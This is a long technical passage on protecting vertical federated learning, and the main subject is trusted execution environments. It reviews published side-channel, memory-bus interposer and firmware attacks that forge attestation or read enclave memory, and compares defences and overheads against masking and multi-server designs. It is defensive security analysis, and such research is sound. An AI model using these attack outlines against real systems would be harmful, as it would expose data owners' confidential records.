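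A pooled design avoids exchanging embeddings and gradients in every training step, which prevents attacks on those messages, but it concentrates the risk in one place. An attacker who breaks the server's enclave in the loan example gets contributions such as 0.5, whereas one who breaks the enclave in a pooled design gets the diagnosis column itself. For data as sensitive as a diagnosis, that is a strong reason to leave the columns with their owners even when a good TEE is available.

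SecretFlow's tutorial also includes a simulation mode for machines without the right hardware, and warns that this mode has neither remote attestation nor memory protection. Training works the same way in both modes, so a successful run doesn't show that the protection is on, and users need a valid attestation report to confirm it.

### Who the parties must trust instead

The parties must first trust the chip maker. With SEV-SNP, they rely on AMD to have built the processor without back doors, to keep its root keys secret, and to ship firmware without exploitable flaws (Asad et al.). Researchers have forged attestation reports on first-generation SEV-SNP processors after extracting the secret behind their signing keys. An insurer that once had to trust a cloud company's whole staff now has to trust fewer people, but a single failure at the chip maker could affect every customer at once.

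SEV-SNP's guarantees depend on nobody attaching equipment to the running computer, so participants must still trust the cloud company not to tamper with the hardware, even though they needn't trust its software. This is awkward when a company hosts the server itself. NVIDIA FLARE's current architecture, described in *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, targets AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs on a company's own premises, with cloud and Intel TDX support to follow. If the bank kept such a server in its own building, the insurer would have to trust the bank not to tamper with it.

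Security depends on the program's authors and reviewers as much as on the chip maker. A server program that added the contributions correctly but also wrote each one to a readable log would still have a valid measurement. The insurer therefore has to read the code, or rely on someone who has, and do so again after every update. Three companies could realistically do this for a program that adds embeddings and runs a small top model, but it is much harder for a protected virtual machine with a full operating system and a machine learning framework.

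Someone also has to check the reports and decide which measurements are acceptable. Fedlearner's workers do this for each other. According to NVIDIA FLARE's documentation, a party can refuse to join a job if another party's report falls below its own standard. Other systems rely on a service run by an outside company. In *challenging the boundaries of cc*, the security firm CENSUS tested Intel TDX with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud and verified the reports through services run by Intel and NVIDIA. The chip makers then vouch for their own chips, which adds little risk for parties that already trust them.

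A cloud company can play a smaller role in the checking. In its guide, Intel tells users on some clouds to fetch its certificate data from a server that the cloud company runs. Intel signs the data, so the cloud company can't forge it, but the company could be slow to pass on updates that mark a firmware version as unsafe.

A valid report at start-up also doesn't verify later events. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measurement usually doesn't cover the training data, which may not exist yet when the program starts. The paper also describes a weakness in attested connections, where the report authenticates a session key that is then kept in the enclave's memory. A participant who extracted the key could send arbitrary updates that would appear to come from the attested program.

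Their alternative protects correctness but not secrecy. Hardware-protected areas that they call exclaves sign a record of every step, with hashes of its input, code and output. An auditor can follow these records from the original data to the finished model. The design keeps no secret keys where software can reach them, so an operator who reads all the memory still can't forge a record. Full exclaves need changes to the chip maker's firmware, so the researchers tested a slightly weaker version on existing AMD processors. In the loan model, the insurer could confirm that the server had added 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 correctly, but the server's operator could read all three numbers.

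## How trusted execution environments leak and how they have been broken

A server in a TEE keeps the insurer's 0.5 from its operator only if the operator cannot work out the value by watching the enclave from outside, the key that signs attestation reports stays secret, and the program inside has no flaw that an attacker can use. Researchers have shown that each of these conditions can fail on recent server processors. Most of their attacks targeted cryptographic keys, so what a failure would mean for a feature party's columns is partly inference.

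### Memory addresses, timing and repeated ciphertext

A side channel reveals data through the side effects of a computation, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. Asad and colleagues explain that a protected virtual machine still shares caches and other processor components with the operator's software, and that the operator decides when to interrupt it. SEV-SNP makes side-channel attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

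How much memory addresses reveal depends on the program. Adding 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 uses the same addresses as adding any other three numbers, but a table lookup uses addresses that depend on the value being looked up. Suppose the insurer's column held one of several hundred diagnosis codes, and a program in the enclave turned each code into 64 numbers by reading one row of a table. Each row would take up 256 bytes, or four of the 64-byte lines in which processors fetch memory. An operator who saw which lines the program read would know the diagnosis, and one who saw only which 4,096-byte page it read could narrow the diagnosis to 16 codes. AMD's bulletin *TDXRay* covers a research tool that traces memory access in Intel TDX virtual machines by both line and page.

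Training boosted trees leaks data in a similar way. The program keeps a running total of gradients for each range of a column and adds each customer's gradient to the total for the right range. The address it writes to reveals the range, which is the same information Weng and colleagues extracted from encrypted messages. Both leaks occur only when the raw column is in an enclave on someone else's machine, as in the pooled designs.

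Timing can expose the insurer's column even if the server only adds embeddings. Some programs skip zeros to save work, and such a program would finish sooner for customers without the diagnosis. Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that a hypervisor may be able to step through a protected virtual machine one instruction at a time, which makes small timing differences easier to measure.

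Repeated ciphertext is harder to avoid. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. In the loan model, a customer without the diagnosis contributes 0 in every batch, while the contribution of a customer with it changes as the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.531 and beyond. If the program writes each batch to the same part of memory, the ciphertext that keeps recurring at each position belongs to customers without the diagnosis.

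The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, which can hold four of the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning, so the operator would see customers in groups of four. If 5% of customers have the diagnosis, about 81% of the groups contain nobody with it, and the operator can rule out everyone in them. Each remaining customer's chance of having the diagnosis rises from 5% to about 27%. To attach names to these results, the operator must know which customer is in which row, as a bank that hosted the server would. Embeddings from a larger local model are safer because they change for every customer after each update, so few ciphertexts repeat.

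Attackers can steal data as well as cryptographic keys. Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal, a 2025 attack that used ciphertext patterns to steal the inputs of neural networks running in a TEE. AMD's current processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, which closes this channel to software when the feature is on. Another attack, PowerHooK, recovered bytes of an encryption key from the processor's power readings. AMD replied that the attack was another way to exploit weaknesses it already knew about.

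### Programs whose memory access does not depend on the data

AMD treats the channels in TDXRay as outside SEV-SNP's guarantee and advises developers to write constant-time code, in which neither the running time nor the memory addresses depend on secret values. A lookup program would read every row of the table and keep only the one it needs, so with 500 diagnosis codes it would read 500 rows per customer instead of one. A boosted-tree program would add a number to every range's total, using 0 for all but the right one. A program that only adds embeddings needs almost no changes, as long as it doesn't skip zeros.

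Constant-time code still produces repeated ciphertext when it writes equal values to memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine by watching the encrypted memory traffic of AMD Zen 5 processors, even though the encryption library OpenSSL was running constant-time code. A program can hide this repetition by adding a fresh random number to each value before writing it to memory, much as secure aggregation masks values. Three companies could write a small program for addition this way, but would have trouble doing the same for a whole machine learning framework.

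### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked record

An operator can use a side channel to learn something about the data in one enclave while it runs. With a stolen attestation key, the operator doesn't need an enclave, because the key can be used to forge proof that ordinary software is running inside one.

With the stolen key, the operator can sign a report that contains the right measurement and the fingerprint of the operator's own public key. The report passes all the insurer's checks, so the insurer encrypts 0.5 for an ordinary program whose memory the operator can read.

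That program would receive the labels and every party's contribution for every customer in every pass through the data. It could add the numbers correctly and return the right errors, so the parties would have no reason to suspect anything. It could also leave out the differential privacy noise it was supposed to add, or send false gradients to influence later contributions.

In some designs, an attacker could get more than embeddings. In Citadel, an attacker with a forged attestation report could get the data owners' decryption keys and decrypt the stored columns. In Fedlearner, a bank could pose as an enclave and read the insurer's messages.

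If the insurer accepts any genuine, up-to-date processor, the stolen key can come from a machine the attacker owns rather than the server that the parties think they are using. This is why *πCreds* (2026), which describes a TEE-based credential system, warns that key extraction "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". However, an attestation key only signs, so it can't decrypt messages that the insurer sent earlier to a genuine enclave. Those were encrypted with separate session keys.

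### Attacks on the memory bus

The memory bus connects the processor to the memory chips. In 2025, two groups showed that someone with physical access to a server can cheaply break its protection by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module.

For the Battering RAM attack, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for less than 50 euros. The board behaves normally at first, then silently redirects protected addresses to memory locations the attacker controls. The attack affects systems with DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel (2025) confirms that it gives an attacker full read and write access to SGX-protected memory and can expose attestation keys. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledges that the confidentiality and integrity of its protected virtual machines are also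 at risk. On an affected SGX server, the attacker could read the insurer's 0.5 directly, without interpreting patterns.

TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Their interposer only records encrypted traffic, and the attacker must also control the server's operating system. The second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. From repeated ciphertexts, they recovered the key an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys, on a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. They could then sign SGX and TDX reports for programs running without protection.

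They also passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. Parties that train on protected GPUs therefore can't rely on the GPU's report to make up for a forged CPU report. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

A third attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. The Hacker News reports that it works against Intel TDX, server versions of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, and that the interposer costs under $200. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine. The interposer silently drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were current. In a training server, the old data might be an earlier set of weights or a counter meant to stop the operator from repeating a step.

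### What the chip makers promise about physical access

Intel and AMD say their TEEs were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for Battering RAM and a related attack. AMD planned no fixes for Battering RAM or, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), for TEE.fail.

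Intel points out that fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have an optional integrity mode that gives more protection against redirected addresses, but TEE.fail only reads data and doesn't redirect addresses. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that an update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

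AMD has made exceptions. After BadRAM, an earlier attack that needed about $10 of equipment according to SecurityWeek, AMD added a check at startup for redirected memory and included the result in attestation reports. Battering RAM gets past a startup check because its interposer starts redirecting memory only after startup. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another physical attack, which could let an attacker run their own code on the security processor. AMD classed it as out of scope but issued fixes as an extra layer of defence.

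Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential computing company, argue that TEE.fail and Battering RAM confirm that physical attacks belong outside what trusted execution environments guarantee. That is reasonable when a cloud company with guarded buildings runs the server and has little interest in a particular insurer's customers. But in vertical training, the operator may be one of the parties, as in MindSpore's design. A bank that hosts the enclave can open the server's case at any time and has a reason to want the insurer's column.

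### Software attacks and the updates that follow

The makers do accept responsibility for attacks that need only software. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde reported one such attack, described in *BreakFAST* (2026), in September 2025. AMD acknowledged that it was within scope and issued an advisory. The embargo on publication lasted until May 2026.

Several other attacks became public in 2026, all against AMD's SEV-SNP. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes one that misleads the security processor during system startup, and Tom's Hardware reports that it succeeded every time. The Hacker News covered the others.

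| Attack | Disclosed | Access needed | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January 2026 | privileged control of the host | running the attacker's code inside a protected virtual machine |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | control of the host's software | reading and changing protected memory, forging attestation reports |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | control of the hypervisor | reading protected data |
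| Mior | November 2026 | control of the hypervisor and the BIOS | reading and changing protected memory, faking attestation reports |

StackWarp affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD released updates for it in July and October 2025, before the disclosure. Fixes for Skyfall and Mior date from August 2026 but also depend on server makers. AMD planned to give those companies the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some servers may remain exposed until their owners install a new BIOS.

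The insurer can guard against outdated servers by rejecting reports that show firmware older than a minimum version. To make this reliable, AMD ties each signing key to a version. The processor derives the key by hashing a root secret repeatedly, more times for older firmware. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so code running under old firmware can calculate the keys for even older versions but not for newer ones. If an operator reinstalls flawed firmware and steals its key, the forged reports still show the old version.

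### The root secret on AMD's Milan processors

In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed that this protection fails on EPYC 7003 processors, known as Milan, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They extracted the root secret using only software. The attacker needs complete control of the host's software and the ability to replace its stored firmware, which whoever runs the server usually has. With the root secret, the attacker can calculate the key for every version and forge reports that show a fully updated machine.

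Shen and Qin's attack combined a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 with a new one. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) covers only the older flaw, which lets an attacker run unauthorised code on the security processor. AMD calls this a legacy attack that its 2021 firmware already prevents. When Shen and Qin reported that they had extracted the root secret, AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action because the attack depended on the earlier flaw.

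AMD's reply doesn't answer Shen and Qin's main point. They say the chip's built-in startup code can't be changed after manufacture and doesn't prevent a return to old firmware. The 2021 fix protected SEV-SNP users by showing the firmware version in attestation reports, but an attacker with the root secret can put any version in the report. AMD's argument would therefore hold only if the root secret had stayed secret.

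Anyone who buys a Milan server has the control the attack requires, so a dishonest operator can attack a server it bought instead of the machine it claims to use. Most of the repairs Shen and Qin propose change the chip or its startup code. The insurer's simplest response is to refuse reports from Milan processors.

### Faults in the protected program

A program can pass attestation and still contain a flaw. Asad and colleagues note that an attacker who can send malicious input through a legitimate channel can exploit a flaw in a protected system just as in an ordinary one. In vertical training, every party has such a channel because it sends messages to the server. If the code that unpacks embeddings had a suitable flaw, the bank might read the insurer's contributions from the enclave's memory without touching the hardware.

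A protected virtual machine also takes input from the host. During startup, the host supplies tables that describe the hardware, and the startup measurement doesn't cover them. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 attack in which a malicious host used these tables to insert code into the protected operating system. The insurer would see the expected measurement even though the operator's code was running beside the agreed program. They also cite attacks in which the host sends false interrupts that the protected system handles wrongly. A small SGX program has fewer such entry points.

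A program's design can also make a stolen key more damaging. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose enclaves all share one master key. They extracted a key from one machine's enclave and used it to get the master key, which let them read the whole network's confidential data without forging attestation. A training server that encrypted all parties' stored data under a single long-lived key would have the same weakness. Separate keys for each party and each session would limit the loss.

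### Guarded buildings and proof of who runs the machine

Locked data centres make physical attacks harder, but people inside can still carry them out. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes, and says the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace.

A guarded building also helps the insurer only if the insurer knows its data are going there, and ordinary attestation doesn't show where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues report that, in response to their work, some TEE users began checking where machines are or accepting only processors on an approved list.

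TEE Anchor, which Sakurai proposed in September 2026, lets the organisation that runs the machines vouch for them. The organisation issues its own certificate for each processor's unique ID, which appears in data signed by the chip maker. When the insurer connects, it checks the ordinary attestation report and the certificate, then compares the two IDs. A report signed with a key from another machine carries that machine's ID, so the comparison fails. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker to act.

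The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX and SGX machines in two commercial clouds. Sakurai measured only running times and didn't try to attack the system. The design also works with AMD's processors and, in emulation, with Arm's.

TEE Anchor assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, and Sakurai leaves dishonest staff and tampering before delivery out of scope. TEE Anchor also can't help the insurer if the bank runs the server, because a certificate from the bank would prove that the machine belongs to the bank, which is what worries the insurer.

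Software-only attacks are another gap. An intruder who gained control of a Milan server that the organisation had certified could steal its key, which would carry a certified ID, and forge reports from anywhere until someone noticed and revoked the certificate. The previous owner of a second-hand processor could do the same with a key extracted before selling it.

Sakurai compares TEE Anchor with several alternatives. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are similar but cover only Intel's TEEs. AMD lets cloud companies sign reports with keys that identify the company, but the scheme doesn't appear to be open to others. Shen and Qin add that the processor's own key protects the channel that delivers these keys, so they depend on the same root secret. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its checks can include members witnessing the machine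 in person, and a majority of members must approve each addition. This process is slower and more expensive, but it suits an insurer that doesn't trust the host, because several organisations have to agree on where the machine is.

### Letting the participants check the server's history

Even if the hardware is secure, the operator can give the enclave an old copy of its saved state and make it repeat a step. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) study this problem for training with correlated noise, which Jin and colleagues also use in one version of their design. Repeating a step is especially dangerous with correlated noise, because a server that reruns the step with different participants could uncover the earlier noise and recover past updates.

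The obvious safeguard against restoring an enclave to an old state is a counter that only goes up, but this is hard to build. Intel has withdrawn SGX's built-in counter. If the counter is on a separate security chip, the enclave can't confirm that the chip is in its own machine rather than in another that the attacker controls. An enclave that never saves its state can't be restored to an old one, but a crash then loses the training progress.

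In Takagi and Hasegawa's design, the participants do the checking. In each round, the enclave produces a signed proof of its current state, and randomly chosen participants check that this state follows from the previous one. The enclave adds up the updates only after they approve. Because the checkers are chosen at random, they are unlikely to all be the operator's accomplices. For example, if a tenth of the participants were accomplices, eight randomly chosen checkers would all be accomplices about once in 100 million rounds. Takagi and Hasegawa report that the extra work for each participant is small and constant.

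Takagi and Hasegawa designed the system for large numbers of devices that may drop out at any time. They rejected having every device check every round because the overhead is too high at that scale. Choosing checkers at random offers little protection with three companies, since a single randomly chosen checker would be the one dishonest company a third of the time. However, three companies could all check every round. The bank, the insurer and the retailer already exchange messages in every step, so each could keep a short fingerprint of the last state and refuse to continue from any other. The insurer would then not have to rely on its partners' checks.

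The checks are only as reliable as attestation, because participants trust a proof when a genuine enclave has signed it. An operator with a stolen attestation key could sign a consistent set of proofs for a program that secretly stored every contribution.

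## Computing time, network traffic and hardware requirements

Protecting vertical training requires extra processor time, network traffic or special hardware, but researchers have measured these on such different tasks that few of the figures can be compared directly. The timings for masking and for the three-server design come from vertical training, while those for trusted execution environments (TEEs) come from other kinds of training. For example, Hui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Horizontal Federated Learning and Secure Distributed Training for Recommendation System*, measured SGX on row-split advertising data. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied a single owner training a model on several protected GPUs.

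The first two rows of the table give processor time, and the others give elapsed time. "Label" and "feature" stand for the label party and an average feature party.

| Method | Task | Machine | Time | Traffic | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, in vFedSec | bank records, 5 batches of 256 | not named | label 1.04 s, feature 0.16 s | label 0.88 MB, feature 0.79 MB | no masks: 0.86 s and 0.05 s, 0.74 MB and 0.66 MB |
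| Homomorphic encryption, estimated in vFedSec | same | not named | label 1,075 s, feature 111 s | label 8.41 MB, feature 8.32 MB | same |
| Three servers, top model only, by Jin and colleagues | photographs, 1 batch of 128 | one laptop, simulated local network | 14.6 s | 454 MB | none |
| Three servers, local models too, by Jin and colleagues | same | same | 132.8 s | 6.2 GB | none |
| SGX with 168 MB, by Zhang and colleagues | small image network | cloud server | 2.9 times as long | not reported | no enclave |
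| SGX with 32 GB per enclave, by Hui and colleagues | advertising clicks, row-split | two-processor server | 2.2 times as long | not reported | no enclave |
| SGX and TDX, by Casella | images, row-split | four servers | SGX about double, TDX slightly longer | not reported | no TEE |
| Four protected GPUs, by Lee and colleagues | six image and language models | partly emulated | 8.7 times as long on average | not reported | no encryption |
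| CPU enclave checking a GPU, in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* | language models, one owner | 64 virtual CPUs and one GPU | 4% to 15% longer | not reported | same GPU, no checks |

### Masks on small models

In the vFedSec test on bank records, masking took 0.19 of the label party's 1.04 seconds, including one key exchange. vFedSec describes the overhead as a relatively small part of the total, which is fair for the label party. For a feature party, masking took 0.11 of 0.16 seconds, roughly tripling its computing time. The share is larger because a feature party in this test has to generate a mask for every number it sends and decrypt the record IDs, but otherwise does little more than multiply a few columns by weights.

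Masking takes a smaller share of a feature party's time as the local model grows. On images of handwritten characters, it took 49% of the time with a small multilayer network and 27% with a convolutional network. Qiu and colleagues also noted, about their earlier tests, that the overhead could be very small compared with the computation in more complex models.

Masking takes up a larger share of computing time in prediction than in training, because training also includes a backward pass. On the bank data, it took 61% of the label party's prediction time and 79% of a feature party's. This overhead matters because the companies will keep using the model long after they finish training it.

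One pass through the 45,211 bank customers takes 177 batches, so masking would add only about 4 seconds of processor time for each feature party.

Masking adds little traffic, because a masked number takes 32 bits, the same as an ordinary one. The extra 0.14 MB, about 16% of what the label party transmits, comes from the public keys and the encrypted record IDs, which are longer than plain IDs. Each party makes a separate mask for every partner, so its work grows in proportion to the number of parties. Three companies would each have less masking work than the five parties in the test.

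Both masking papers report processor time and bytes transferred but not elapsed time, and Qiu and colleagues simulated all the parties in software. Over a real network, each training step needs about four messages in sequence. The label party sends the batch to the server, which forwards it to the other parties. They send back embeddings, and the server returns the gradients. With a delay of 20 milliseconds per message, the waiting would add up to about 14 seconds over 177 batches. Unprotected training has the same delay, so the companies would probably notice the network delay more than the time added by masking.

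### How much faster than encryption?

*Secure Vertical Federated Learning Under Unreliable Connectivity* reports that vFedSec is at least 690 times faster than homomorphic encryption and generates at least 9.6 times less traffic. The 690 figure comes from the label party in a test on census records, where encryption took 509 seconds and masking took 0.74 seconds. The ratio for the feature parties in the bank test was slightly lower, at 682.

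The encryption figure in this comparison is an estimate. The researchers timed two operations per batch, encrypting a weight matrix and multiplying an unencrypted matrix by the encrypted one. They used one Python library for the Paillier scheme and another that provides a Python interface to Microsoft's SEAL. They consider the result a minimum because real protocols encrypt, decrypt and exchange messages several times. It would be a minimum for a system built from the same slow operations, but a better program could need far fewer of them.

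The SEAL figures show how much room there is. The label party has 57 encoded columns and produces 64 numbers per customer, so five batches of 256 customers need

$$57\times 64\times 256\times 5\approx 4.7\text{ million}$$

multiplications. Dividing 1,075 seconds by this gives 0.23 milliseconds per multiplication. The small image network gives the same 0.23 milliseconds for its 5.2 million multiplications. The estimate therefore seems to be the cost of one encrypted multiplication, repeated for every pair of numbers. SEAL can pack thousands of numbers into one encrypted message and multiply them all in a single operation, which would greatly reduce the count.

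The larger claim, a speedup of 910 to 38,000 times depending on the encryption library and batch size, appears in both papers. It comes from an even smaller test, which multiplies a batch with eight columns by an 8 × 8 weight matrix. The encryption libraries had no matrix operations, so the researchers used nested Python loops. They left the masking side without optimised matrix code too, so the test compares two slow programs. They acknowledge that languages such as C++ suit larger matrices better.

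Masking is almost certainly much faster than encryption, because adding a random number is far simpler than calculating with encrypted numbers. But we can't tell from these tests whether it is 10 or 1,000 times faster than a well-built encrypted system. A bank and an insurer training without a third party also can't benefit from masking's speed, and would have to compare encryption with a TEE instead.

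### Three servers on one laptop

Jin and colleagues ran all three servers on a single MacBook Pro, using one processor thread. They simulated a local network with a speed of 1 gigabit per second and a delay of 1 millisecond. At 14.6 seconds per batch, one pass through the photographs (390 batches) takes about 1.6 hours and generates about 177 GB of network traffic. The 20 passes in their main accuracy tests would take about 32 hours and generate about 3.5 TB.

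Updating the local models as well would take about 12 days and 49 TB of network traffic. The gain at ε = 8 was less than one percentage point, so few companies would find this worthwhile.

The network matters even more when the servers are far apart. With a speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of 20 milliseconds, a batch took 83 seconds for the top model alone and 687 seconds with the local models. At that rate, 20 passes would take about a week for the top model alone and about two months with the local models.

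Sending 454 MB over the slower connection takes about 18 seconds, and the whole batch took less than 15 seconds on the fast one. At least 50 of the 83 seconds must therefore come from the slower connection's higher latency, which adds time whenever the servers wait for one another's messages. Since faster processors wouldn't shorten these waits, the machines would have to be closer together, for example in the same data centre. However, one operator would then have physical access to all three, which weakens the separation that the design relies on.

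Computing time and network traffic depend strongly on the size of the top model, which in these tests is a single layer. The layer has about 20,000 weights when each of the two parties sends 1,000 numbers and there are 10 classes. Sending 512 numbers each halves the number of weights, and this cut the traffic to 234 MB and the time to 7.7 seconds. With 1,000 numbers each and 26 classes of letters, the layer has 2.6 times as many weights, and the traffic also rose by a factor of 2.6, to 1.2 GB.

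A model for the bank, the insurer and the retailer might take 64 numbers from each and produce one output, which requires 192 weights. If traffic keeps falling in proportion to model size, a batch of 128 customers would need only about 4 MB. The study included no model that small, and some overhead won't shrink with the model, but the three-server design may be much more practical for customer tables than for images.

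The test ran on one laptop thread, and real servers have more computing power, so they would need less time for the same work. But the measured times cover only the training itself and leave out work that real operators would have to do. The researchers generated some of the random material for the calculation beforehand, and operators would have to produce that too, along with the noise for differential privacy. Secretly shuffling the records adds about a minute and a half to each pass, which takes 1.6 hours without it.

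### Memory inside an enclave

SGX keeps an enclave's data in a reserved part of memory called the enclave page cache. When a program needs more space than the cache has, the processor encrypts some of the data and moves it to ordinary memory, then decrypts and checks it when the program next needs it.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit while building Citadel. The largest machine in Azure's SGX range at the time had 32 GB of memory, but only 168 MB of it was available to enclaves. When they trained a small image network in one enclave with batches of 8 or 16 images, the program only slightly exceeded the limit, but training took 2.9 times as long as outside the enclave, mainly because the processor encrypts everything it writes to memory. Larger batches made training faster outside the enclave but eventually made it slower inside, because the processor had to move more data in and out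 of enclave memory.

Citadel spreads training across multiple enclaves. With 32 training enclaves, it processed data 4.7 to 19.6 times as fast as with one, and it took less than 1.73 times as long as the same system without SGX.

In their 2023 survey, Yang and colleagues still described the use of TEEs in vertical training as "under-explored" and named limited memory as a major obstacle. Newer servers have largely removed that obstacle. Hui and colleagues gave each enclave 32 GB on an Intel Ice Lake server, almost 200 times what Citadel had. They trained a model to predict ad clicks, with one server for the weights and four workers holding different rows. The model learned as quickly per step and reached about the same accuracy as without SGX, but training still took 2.2 times as long. It took 1.6 times as long in a second arrangement, where one owner distributes data to two workers.

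Casella measured the time added by the enclave separately from the time added by encrypting the connections. Over 100 rounds of training on images, the SGX runs took between 2 hours 24 minutes and 3 hours 49 minutes. Encrypting the connections added 10 to 25 minutes, or 4% to 13%, so SGX itself caused most of the doubling in time. Protected virtual machines with Intel TDX added only a little time, which is a good reason to prefer them if the parties are willing to trust a whole operating system.

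The coordinating server in vertical federated learning does less work than the enclaves in any of these tests. In the bank test, each party sends 16,384 numbers per batch, or 64 KB. Even the old memory limit of 168 MB would hold thousands of such messages, although a full machine learning framework could fill it by itself. A small program that adds embeddings and runs a small top model would probably slow down less than these figures suggest.

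Defences against side channels, such as constant-time code, would increase the overhead. None of these tests included such defences, so the results don't reflect the full overhead of an enclave that hides its data from a determined operator.

### Encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU

Large top models need GPUs, and many GPUs in use today have no protected mode. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, these include NVIDIA's V100, A100 and RTX 4090. The H100 and H200 have one, but data moving between the CPU and GPU must pass through a staging area in ordinary memory.

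The operator could read that staging area or tap the connection, so the sender encrypts the data and adds a tag that reveals tampering. The receiver decrypts the data and checks the tag. Lee and colleagues measured about 1.8 GB per second for this encryption on their CPU, while NVIDIA reports 4 GB per second for its own version.

Encryption at 1.8 GB per second may be fast enough for a vertical server with one GPU. In the three-server image tests, two parties each send 1,000 numbers for each of 128 records, or about 1 MB per batch in total. Encrypting that much takes 0.6 milliseconds, and encrypting the returned gradients takes about the same. This estimate ignores the fixed overhead of each transfer, and Lee and colleagues did not test a vertical server.

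Training on several GPUs is much slower, because the GPUs exchange gradients in every step and the connections between them need encryption too. In the usual arrangement, the GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it. With $n$ GPUs and $k$ exchanges per step, the number of encryption and checking operations is

$$4k(n-1)$$

For four GPUs, that comes to 60 for ResNet-50, an image network with 5 exchanges per step, and 1,704 for the largest GPT-2 language model, which has 142. In the tests, four protected GPUs took 3.3 times as long per step as unprotected ones for ResNet-50 and about 42 times as long for the two GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 figures are partly due to the set-up, because each GPU had memory for only one text at a time and did little computing between exchanges. With eight GPUs, the average slowdown across the models was 16 times.

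Most of this overhead depends on the size of the chunks in which GPUs send gradients. They normally send many small chunks so that they can keep computing in the meantime. When Lee and colleagues sent fewer, larger chunks, the slowdown for the largest GPT-2 model fell to a factor of 3 on four GPUs and 1.6 on two.

These multi-GPU figures are emulated. NVIDIA hadn't released a driver that supported several protected GPUs in one virtual machine, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs. On a single H100, times with these programs differed from those in the real protected mode by up to 16% for the image networks and by 1.3% on average for the language models. This check didn't cover gradient transfers between GPUs, which cause most of the slowdown. NVIDIA's own hardware may handle these transfers faster, and its newer Blackwell GPUs have fuller support for protected training.

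### A trusted CPU that checks an untrusted GPU

A company that can't replace its older GPUs could run everything in a protected CPU, but this is slow. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* estimates that training with differential privacy would take 8.0 to 9.2 times as long this way as on a GPU for language models, and 20 times as long for an image network. These estimates are extrapolated from brief measurements, which covered five training steps for the language models.

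A 2026 proposal has an ordinary GPU compute the gradients and the protected CPU recalculate a random sample of them. The CPU releases the random seed for each step's noise only after the GPU has sent its gradient, so a dishonest operator can't adjust the gradient to cancel the noise. Both then use the seed to make the same update, so each step only requires sending one gradient to the CPU and a short seed back.

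The chance of catching a cheating operator follows from the same formula as in VeFIA's spot checks. If the CPU checks 10% of the steps, it has a 99.5% chance of catching an operator who cheats in 50 steps. The checks run in the background during training, and the system issues a certificate only after they all pass.

GPUs and CPUs round results slightly differently, so the checks must allow small differences. An attacker could hide many small changes within that allowance. The system therefore adds up the differences it finds and stops the run if the total grows too large.

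At a 10% checking rate, the language models took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than on the GPU without checks. A single pass with the RoBERTa-large model, one of the larger tests, took 1,724 seconds without checks and 1,911 with them, compared with an estimated 15,590 in the protected CPU alone. At a 15% rate, the overhead rose to between 11.7% and 30.2%, because the CPU could no longer always keep up.

Checking was harder for images, with an overhead on CIFAR-10 of 13.0% when 2% of steps were checked and 30.6% when 5% were. The chance of catching at least one of 50 dishonest steps is about 64% at the 2% rate and 92% at the 5% rate, so checking 2% gives much weaker assurance than the language tests did.

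The tests also used powerful hardware. The protected virtual machine had 64 virtual CPUs and 512 GB of memory. The GPU was an RTX PRO 6000, a recent model that Lee and colleagues list as having its own protected mode, but the researchers treated it as untrusted. On an old GPU, each training step would take longer and the CPU would have more time for its checks, so the percentage overhead might well be lower.

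The design tolerates up to 50 dishonest steps, a limit chosen because operators who used that many or fewer to improve the model gained little accuracy, and membership attacks worked no better than after honest training. An operator with a different aim could do more damage. If all the dishonest steps concentrated on one person's record, the worst-case analysis allows ε to grow by a factor of hundreds. At a 10% checking rate, an operator who cheated in only five steps would escape every check 59% of the time.

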